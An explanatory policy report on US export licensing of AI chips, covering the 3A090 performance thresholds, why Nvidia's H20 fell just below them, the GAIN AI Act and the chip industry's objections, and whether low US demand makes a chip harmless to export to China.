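# Does export licensing of AI chips protect US national security, or only add regulatory burden?

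## What is an export licence for an AI chip, and which chips need one?

An export licence is government permission that a seller must obtain before sending a controlled item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States has long required licences for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022 it has also required them for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips sold to buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides licence applications.

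Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, write that balancing national security and export competitiveness has troubled Congress and the executive branch for decades. AI chips have revived this problem. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the American chip industry, argued that extending licence requirements to chips with limited US demand would not seem to address a national security risk and would add needless burden. Others regard control of computing power as one of the strongest security tools the United States has. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the law tells the government to weigh, and both are hard to understand without knowing roughly which chips need a licence.

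### What AI chips do and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using huge amounts of text, images or other data, until the model gives useful output. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how graphics processing units (GPUs) took over this work. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which also requires many small calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor can do at the same time. The computing power available to train or run models is usually called compute.

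Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the AI chip market. Its American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in raw performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues expect no major shift, in part because Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, remains ahead of the alternatives. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Huawei is the leading designer in China.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips Nvidia designs, including the "Hopper" generation, to which the H100, H200 and H20 belong. US export law still applies to these chips under the foreign direct product rule, which can cover goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or software.

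### How a licence works

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS's list of controlled items covers AI chips under code 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. For each entry, the rules specify the groups of countries to which sellers need a licence to ship. China is in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.

The licence requirement depends on the buyer as well as the destination, because a Chinese company could otherwise avoid it by taking delivery in a third country. A seller needs a licence for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. Separate rules cover named companies and forbidden uses such as military intelligence, missiles and nuclear weapons. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence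 for a product outside the published thresholds, a power Congress provided for in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The seller applies to BIS online and describes the goods, the parties and the purpose. For chips in the H200's class, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires the chip's technical specifications, a description of physical security at the receiving site and a list of customers in China and seven other places who would use the chips over a network. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment before it leaves.

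The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review the application alongside BIS, under a procedure that dates from a 1995 executive order. They normally have 30 days to make a recommendation, and agencies that disagree can escalate the case through a series of committees as far as the President. The U.S. Code requires Commerce to give applicants the reason for any refusal and forbids it to charge a fee. It also includes a non-binding "sense of Congress" that decisions should generally come within about 30 days.

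BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it, and can suspend or revoke a licence later. The decision largely depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no starting presumption. When BIS moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it predicted 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

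Some sales escape the process through a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet stated conditions.

### The thresholds in entry 3A090

Two measures decide whether a processor falls under the entry. Total processing performance (TPP) is the rules' measure of speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. A chip that handles shorter numbers can usually do proportionally more operations per second, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives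 the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, which has a TPP of 4,800 at either length. If the values differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one. The calculation excludes speed-ups from skipping zeros in the data.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable area, which is the area in square millimetres of all its logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Limiting it stops designers from getting around a TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, for the buyer to wire together.

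| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip that meets the criteria in any one row falls under the entry, whether its maker calls it a GPU, a tensor processor or something else. Paragraph b is the less strict of the two because its data-centre chips can qualify for an exception, which requires the seller to notify BIS before a sale to China and allows shipment if BIS does not object.

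The rules are looser still for chips made for other markets, such as gaming cards. If the maker neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800, paragraphs a and b do not apply, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above, the chip is controlled but eligible for the notification route. This spares ordinary consumer goods, but it means that two chips with the same speed and density can face different rules because of what their makers designed them for and how they marketed them.

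A third paragraph, c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacks that sit beside an AI processor. It applies to stacks sold separately, not to memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing.

Contract manufacturers cannot always tell what a customer's design will do, so they and the firms that package chips must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can rebut the presumption if a designer accepted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attests to the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, or if they show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

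### Why the H20 fell below the line

Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its 8-bit rate of 296 trillion operations a second gives the same TPP (296 × 8 = 2,368). The H100 and H200 share a processor that performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,832.

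| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | about 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | about 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | about 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s |

The speeds come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes large sales. The memory figures for the H20 and H100 come from Tom's Hardware. The densities are calculated from the area of the silicon die that all three chips use, 814 square millimetres.

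The H20 meets none of the tests for control. Its TPP is 2,368, less than half the 4,800 required by the first test of paragraph a. Its density is 2.9, below the minimums of 5.92 in the second test of paragraph a and 3.2 in the second test of paragraph b. It is dense enough for the first test of paragraph b, but that test also requires a TPP of at least 2,400, which the H20 misses by 32 points, a little over 1%. It would have been controlled if it performed 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second instead of 148 trillion.

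Nvidia did this deliberately, by taking the large Hopper die and disabling much of its computing circuitry. The disabled circuitry still counts towards the chip's area, so performance density fell along with speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described the result as "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia had done something similar before. The original test, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed and slowed the connection. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with paragraphs a and b, which covered both chips. When a threshold is a published number, engineers can design a chip to fall just below it, and a company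 with a large market for such chips has a strong incentive to do so.

The H100 and H200 both exceed the 4,800 threshold more than three times over. Some sources give larger multiples. The Institute for Progress puts both chips at almost ten times the threshold, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200 at nine times more than the permitted maximum. These multiples are consistent with the lower threshold of 1,600, which applies to data-centre chips of such high density.

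The table also shows that the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed but more memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory. Processing speed usually limits training, but memory bandwidth is often the limit when a trained model writes an answer, because the chip has to read through the model's weights again for each new fragment of text. If those weights fill 70 gigabytes, the H20, at 4,000 gigabytes a second, can read them at most 57 times a second, while the H100, at 3,350, can read them at most 48 times. That advantage of about 19% is close to the figure from SemiAnalysis, which put the H20 over 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. The dispute over the H20 arose because neither paragraph a nor paragraph b tests memory bandwidth, so a chip could fall below the control threshold and still be very good at running trained models.

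TPP can also overstate how much faster a new generation of chips is. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Some of this lead comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 supports but the H20 and H200, both from the older Hopper generation, do not. The Institute for Progress points out that developers cannot use 4-bit operations for every task, particularly in training. By its figures, a server with eight B300s is only 2.25 times as fast at 8 bits as one with eight H200s.

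### Which destinations, and the AI Diffusion Rule

The list of destinations has changed more than the thresholds. From October 2023, the licence requirement covered the embargoed countries in Group D:5 and most countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States lists over national security and missile technology concerns. In January 2025 near the end of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS judged the expansion necessary for national security, and created new exceptions meant to ease sales to destinations that raised no such concern.

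Industry objected strongly. In its comments, SIA (2025) described the rule as a worldwide licensing regime with country-by-country quotas, covering mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". It rejected as "simply incorrect" BIS's statement that the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts still applied.

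BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended that uncertainty in November 2026 with a formal rescission. It restored the earlier country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer, country or use that the rules do not allow. Buyers in those five countries with American headquarters or an American parent do not need a licence if the seller reports the transactions. The rule also covers remote access, the use of chips over a network, which BIS had not treated as an export before.

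### What the law says controls are for

The Export Control Reform Act sets a standard for judging any of these rules. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code, allows export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for two purposes. One is to restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security. The other is to significantly further US foreign policy or meet international obligations.

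Under the Act, controls should also preserve US military superiority and focus on core technologies that could pose a serious security threat. The government must keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership, which, according to the Act, requires companies that can compete in global markets. Congress also recognised that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources, so it ordered Commerce to set up a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign product exists in quantities large enough to make a control or a licence refusal ineffective. The system must be transparent, predictable and timely.

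Advocates of strict controls can cite this text's references to military potential and superiority, while chipmakers can cite its references to competitiveness and foreign supply. Congress did not rank these aims, and it wrote that officials may use their authority only to further all of them. A control must therefore have a security benefit, but the existence of a benefit or a burden is not enough to settle whether the control is necessary.

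American demand for the item is not part of the core test. It used to be relevant, because the Export Administration Act of 1979 listed a third ground for controls, protecting the domestic economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials", which meant making sure that American buyers got goods before foreign ones. The opening paragraph of the 2018 policy omits that ground and keeps the aim of denying a capability to a rival state, whatever American buyers want. Supply still matters in a narrower way, because Commerce must refuse a licence if the export would do significant harm to the defence industrial base. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, that harm includes a likely drop in the US supply of something a federal agency would buy.

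The standard is hard to enforce in court because Congress exempted BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. BIS may also issue rules under the Act without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, as it did with the H200 rule. In practice, whether a control is "necessary" is a question for the executive branch, Congress and public debate.

### Timeline

- **October 2022:** BIS creates entry 3A090 and requires a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China.
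- **October 2023:** BIS drops the connection-speed test and adds performance density, which brings the A800 and H800 under control.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforces.
- **April 2025:** The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- **December 2025:** The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the sales.
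- **January 2026:** BIS replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China.
- **November 2026:** BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute remotely to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

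## What did the chip industry object to, and did it describe the bill correctly?

SIA's argument about chips with limited US demand comes from its campaign against the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Supporters hoped to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the text in his package of amendments to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also filed it as a separate amendment, and Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, offered a nearly identical one in the House.

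On 5 September 2025, SIA's president, John Neuffer (2025), wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, asking them to keep the Act out of the final NDAA. He called the Act "an unprecedented expansion in scope and intent of export controls".

The sponsors wanted chipmakers to serve American buyers first. They wrote in the bill's non-binding opening section (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025) that demand for advanced AI chips far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting many months for them, and that production for arms-embargoed countries was taking up factory capacity that could have served Americans. Warren said that small businesses and startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants" (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

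All of this concerns supply, meaning who gets scarce chips first. But the same opening section also called for Commerce to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if no American was waiting for one. The aim there was to keep computing power from a rival. The binding part of the bill, however, dealt almost entirely with supply.

### How the bill would have worked

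In the Senate text, a processor counted as an "advanced integrated circuit" if it met any one of three tests:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, or bandwidth to other chips of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two.

The two density tests reuse numbers from entry 3A090. The bandwidth test was new, and it closed the gap Nvidia had used for the H20, whose memory bandwidth is nearly three times the bill's limit. Moolenaar's version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), also covered anything BIS already classified under 3A090 or 4A090 and any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

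Sellers would have needed a licence to send a covered chip, or a product containing one, anywhere outside Country Groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. These groups are mostly US allies and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose governments coordinate controls on nuclear exports.

The bill applied a much stricter procedure to a shorter list of destinations: countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and "countries of concern". It defined a country of concern as one that the Director of National Intelligence judges to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Under the bill, a shipment to Germany would have needed no licence, one to Malaysia would have needed a licence, and one to China would have needed a licence and a certification that Americans had been given priority.

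To make that certification, a company that had decided to sell to a Chinese buyer would have had to post a notice that American buyers could see, giving the price, quantity and other terms. It would then have had to wait at least 15 business days, during which any American person or company could ask to buy some or all of the chips on those terms. Those Americans would have had a right of first refusal, meaning the seller had to give them preference over the Chinese buyer.

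The seller also had to certify three things about its business:

- It had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one.
- It could not foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing production capacity for American buyers.
- It was not offering foreigners better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS had to deny any licence application that lacked the certification, and could still, on other grounds, deny one that included it.

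### The letter's claims against the text

Neuffer wrote that the bill required "a presumption of denial for all license applications" from companies unable to certify that no American wanted the chips. The bill was stricter than a presumption of denial, because BIS would have had to refuse these applications without exception. But the rule did not apply to "all" applications, because only those for embargoed countries and countries of concern needed a certification. Neuffer never mentioned this limit, and a reader of the letter could easily conclude that a sale to Malaysia or Chile would have to wait until American buyers had declined the chips.

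Others blurred the same distinction. *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described American buyers getting priority over "overseas orders" in general. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, did the same. Its spokesman Chris MacKenzie wrote in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* that sellers would have to fill American orders "before selling advanced AI chips abroad".

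The figure of **more than 140 new countries** is about right as a count of the places where sellers would have needed a licence. The exempt groups contain roughly 50 of the world's 195 or so countries, which leaves about 145. All of these would have been new for chips that had needed no licence before. But for chips already in entry 3A090, BIS was requiring licences for several dozen of these countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule formally covered the rest, though BIS was not enforcing it.

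Neuffer called it "virtually impossible for any company" to certify what the bill asked. The best evidence for his claim is that the September texts did not define "backlog". Chipmakers build many chips to order, and production takes months, so an American order placed a week earlier and running on schedule might have counted as backlog. The seller also had to certify that it could not "foresee" a shortage, and the texts set no time limit or standard of reasonableness. The bill did tell BIS to publish metrics for backlogs and foreseeable shortages within 90 days, and sensible ones could have made the certification workable for a chip in good supply. A seller could not honestly have made the certification for a chip that was sold out in the United States, but the sponsors intended that.

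According to Neuffer, any US person could halt exports indefinitely, even by merely "signaling an interest in procurement". The right of first refusal itself did not go that far, since an American had to ask to buy on the posted terms, and a seller who lost the Chinese customer would have gained an American one at the same price. But the September texts set no deadline for completing the purchase, no penalty for a request made in bad faith, and no standard for how serious a request had to be to count towards a backlog. Someone with no intention of paying might therefore have held up a sale, at least until BIS wrote rules against it.

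Neuffer added that the bill would prevent companies from moving chips between their own offices. The bill contained no exemption for such transfers, so he was right that they could need a licence. It is unclear how a right of first refusal would apply to a transfer that involved no sale.

The letter was largely right that the bill would make sellers disclose business secrets. The bill required sellers to reveal the price and quantity of each proposed sale, and required BIS to build a portal where US persons could view the details. AMD and Nvidia are both US persons, so each could have read the other's offers to Chinese customers, which makes Neuffer's worry about competition law reasonable. The bill was less clear on whether the notice had to name the customer.

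**Gaming consoles.** This claim sounds far-fetched, but the arithmetic supports it for at least one machine. Sony puts the peak speed of the PlayStation 5 Pro, whose processor AMD designed, at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Assume that this figure counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as is usual, and that it includes no speed-up from skipping zeros. Assume also an applicable area of about 280 square millimetres, roughly the size of the whole chip. Then:

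TPP = 300 × 8 = 2,400

Performance density = 2,400 ÷ 280 ≈ 8.6

The chip's TPP is exactly at the 2,400 limit and well above the 1,600 limit, and its density is more than enough for either test. Slight rounding in Sony's figure would not matter, because the chip would still meet the 1,600 test. If the figure did include a doubling from skipped zeros, the TPP would be only 1,200, below both limits. Microsoft's rival console, the Xbox Series X, performs just over 12 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 390, far below both limits.

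BIS's existing rules exempt the PlayStation chip as a consumer product with a TPP below 4,800. The September bill had no such exemption. A lawyer might have read one into the Senate text's reference to integrated circuits "as defined" in entry 3A090, but if that phrase limited the bill to chips already controlled, the bandwidth test would have had almost no effect. The House text did not contain the phrase. Neuffer was right that the bill covered consumer products.

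The September texts wrote the thresholds into law and gave BIS no power to change them, so only Congress could have raised them as chips improved. Neuffer's reference to thresholds for "memory chips" is harder to match to the text, because the bandwidth test applied to chips with processing units, not to memory sold separately. Moolenaar's version would have covered separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but only by incorporating entry 3A090, which BIS can amend.

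Neuffer wrote that some of the chips in question "have limited demand in the United States". He argued that requiring licences for them did not appear to address any national security threat and would needlessly burden sellers with rules that were hard to meet. He named no chip and gave no sales figures. The obvious candidate is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and which the bandwidth test covered.

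This argument is in some tension with the claim that nobody could certify. If few Americans want a chip, few will exercise a right of first refusal, and there should be no backlog of requests for it. The bill's reference to a "comparable" chip complicates this, because BIS might have treated a queue for H200s as a reason to stop exports of H20s. Even so, a chip that Americans did not want was the easiest kind to certify, and the burden Neuffer described would have consisted mostly of the notice, the three-week wait and the licence application. Whether such a chip poses a security risk is a separate question that American demand may not settle.

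### The narrower versions of October and November

In late October, Moolenaar introduced a rewritten bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), which changed most of the provisions that SIA had criticized.

| Provision | September amendments | October House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | All countries outside Groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 | Buyers located or headquartered in Group D:5, Group E, Hong Kong or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there |
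| Chips not designed or marketed for data centres | Covered if they meet a test | Excluded |
| Meaning of "backlog" | Undefined | Orders, contracts or formal requests that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times |
| Duty on an American who asks to buy | None stated | Take "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days |
| Forecast of shortages | Seller "cannot foresee" one | Seller "cannot reasonably foresee" one in the next 12 months |
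| Technical thresholds | Fixed | BIS may add new ones after 24 months |

On 6 November Banks introduced a Senate counterpart, *S. 3150* (2025), with Warren, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that the Senate bill also left out chips "not designed or marketed for data centers".

These changes resolved the objections about consoles and the 140 countries. They also resolved most of the complaint about backlogs, because an order on a normal production schedule no longer counted as a backlog, and an American could not hold up a sale just by expressing interest. The October bill was stricter in one respect. The September amendments had applied only according to the chips' destination, while the new text also covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

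SIA's other objections still applied. Sellers still had to give public notice of a sale, although BIS would now consult the public before deciding which details to require. BIS could add thresholds but not relax the existing ones. BIS still had to deny any application without a certification, and the bandwidth test still covered the H20.

The October bill also offered an exemption to "trusted" American companies, which could send chips to data centres outside countries of concern without the licences that BIS's existing rules required, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, meet security standards and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%.

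### For and against

Chipmakers still opposed the bill after it was rewritten. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, a news summary from the last days of the NDAA negotiations, lists Nvidia and SIA as opponents and Microsoft among the supporters. That split closely matches their commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, while Microsoft buys them in huge quantities and runs data centres around the world, so it stood to gain from both first refusal and the trusted-company exemption.

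Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a commentary on the November version, makes the most careful economic case against the bill. It argues that a Chinese buyer would offer less or go elsewhere, knowing that an American could take the chips at the last minute, after negotiations. Foreign chipmakers could read the public notices and undercut the price while keeping their own prices private. The commentary also calls the new definitions too loose, since a shortage that nobody predicted can look obvious to a regulator a year later, and a delay at a contract manufacturer could create a backlog through no fault of the seller. Any right of first refusal creates the bargaining problem. The hindsight problem is more manageable, because the October bill limited the forecast to material information known to the seller.

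In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell calls the bill protectionism. He argues that it rationed less advanced chips in favour of American buyers, which he considers industrial policy with little to do with security. He describes these chips as "not otherwise restricted for Chinese users", but the H20 had needed a licence since April 2025. His broader point is stronger, because a rule that lets a chip go to China as soon as no American wants it is a poor way to keep computing power from China.

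Howell also argues that the shortage did not exist. He cites Nvidia's assurance that it never deprives American customers to serve foreign ones, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings adds that electricity was the tighter limit, quoting Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. Yet Microsoft backed the bill, whose sponsors said that American buyers could not get chips. Hood's remark does not settle whether there was a shortage, because the sponsors were concerned about startups and universities, which may wait for chips even when Microsoft does not.

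If chips were plentiful, as opponents suggested, most sellers could have certified that they had no backlog, and the bill would mainly have required time and disclosure from them. But if certification was impossible because orders were piling up, the sponsors were right about the shortage. SIA's position is consistent only if the problem was the vague definition of a backlog, and the October bill did much to fix that.

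Some supporters were concerned about more than supply. When the Senate passed the bill in October, MacKenzie pointed out in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for the Chinese market more powerful than the H100. A chip's power matters a great deal to anyone who would rather China did not get it, but has no bearing on who should get to buy it first.

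### What became of the bill

The White House opposed the Act from the start. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans in September 2025 to drop it, warning that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips. The Senate still included the GAIN language in the NDAA it passed on 9 October. That language includes the right of first refusal and the backlog certification, according to a summary by Mondaq, a legal news site.

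The House bill had no equivalent, and negotiators left the provision out of the final fiscal 2026 NDAA. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, attributes the omission to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips. In July 2026, Banks claimed that the rule incorporated GAIN's "core principles" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Khawam explains that the rule caps shipments of each chip to China at 50% of that chip's US sales. This protects American supply without giving any American buyer a claim on a particular shipment. It also reverses SIA's argument about limited US demand, because the cap allows the fewest exports of chips that few Americans buy.

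In April 2026, Banks and Warren introduced their version of a successor bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It kept GAIN's bandwidth test and the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres, but dropped the right of first refusal. Instead of asking the seller to vouch for American supply, it required BIS to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before approving a licence, that the sale would not harm the availability of chips for Americans, national security, or the US lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. This answered SIA's complaint about an impossible certification by moving the burden to the government, and it made denial an explicit test alongside supply.

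The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA included a version of the Act, as did the compromise text that the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the compromise text would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. They cite Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said it would also ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, for 18 months.

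Nvidia's influence in Congress had weakened by then. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that support for the new measures grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about the diversion of chips to China. As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the final bill.

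## Does low demand in the United States make a chip harmless?

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but SIA's point about chips with limited American demand applies to any licensing rule. Neuffer made it in a couple of sentences and left part of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Few Americans want the chip.
2. The licensing rule exists to make sure that Americans get chips before foreign buyers do.
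3. So, for this chip, the rule protects no American buyer.
4. The rule serves no other security purpose for this chip.
5. So requiring a licence for it only adds burden.

Steps 1 to 3 concern this supply purpose. They are persuasive on that point, because priority access to a chip does not help buyers who do not want it. The bill's statement of policy also supports them. For chips with a TPP below 4,800, the text in the Congressional Record called for restrictions only while Americans were "waiting and unable to acquire those same chips".

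Step 4 is much weaker, and the conclusion does not follow without it. A control can also be meant to deny computing power to a rival state, regardless of demand in the United States. Neuffer wrote that the bill covered technologies that posed no security concern, such as gaming consoles, but he did not discuss what a Chinese company could do with the other chips.

Low demand in the United States is poor evidence that a chip is harmless, because demand depends on what else people can buy. An American company that can order Nvidia's latest chips has little reason to buy a slower one, but the slower chip may be the best available to a Chinese company that cannot order the latest. Low demand would be more reassuring if Chinese buyers did not want the chip either.

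### The H20

The H20 satisfies step 1. The analyst Richard Windsor doubted that Nvidia could sell it in other markets when the government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, according to Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*. He put its computing throughput at about 14% of the H100's. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter in which the requirement took effect, and a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments. A charge that large suggests Nvidia saw little market for the chip outside China.

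Americans had little use for the H20 because its processing speed is low. But its memory bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's, and whether speed or bandwidth matters more depends on how many requests a chip handles at once. To produce the next fragment of text, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with each. When it serves several users together, it reads the weights once but repeats the arithmetic for each user. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory when it has few users, and processing speed becomes the limit as the number grows.

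If each weight takes up one byte, the switch comes at this number of users:

users = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

H20: 296 trillion ÷ (2 × 4.0 trillion) = 37

H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion) ≈ 295

With up to 37 users, the H20 produces 19% more text than the H100. Beyond that, its total output stops growing while the H100's keeps rising. The H100 catches up at about 44 users, and at 295 it produces nearly seven times as much. This simple calculation leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for every user. Long documents and chains of reasoning make that record larger, so memory can remain the limit even with many users. The common claim that the H20 is about 20% faster at inference is therefore badly wrong for some work, though true for the rest.

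The GAIN AI Act has three technical tests, and only the bandwidth test covers the H20. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision to allow H20 sales. If so, some of its supporters wanted to deny China chips, even though most of the binding text dealt with supply.

#### The licence requirement and its reversal

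*The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) shortly before the government acted in April 2025, made the security case against the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock of them. IFP argued that inference had become part of building advanced models as well as running them. Developers use it to generate training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

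IFP also argued that the orders probably broke an existing rule, which bars exporting chips to China for use in a "supercomputer" even if they fall outside entry 3A090. The regulations define a supercomputer partly by a total performance threshold. To stay below it, the buyers would have had to spread their chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s. That would be odd, since AI data centres benefit from putting many chips together.

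The government gave a similar reason on 9 April, when it told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China needed a licence because of the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer there or divert them to one. According to Nvidia's securities filing (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that it applied to AMD's MI308 as well. The purpose was to deny the chips to supercomputers in China, and it did not depend on US demand for the H20.

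In July the administration changed course, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of a truce in the trade war with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the change by saying the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that sales would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Nvidia had long argued that controls helped its Chinese competitors. These are reasons to think selling the chip would do more good than harm, but its capabilities had not changed since April.

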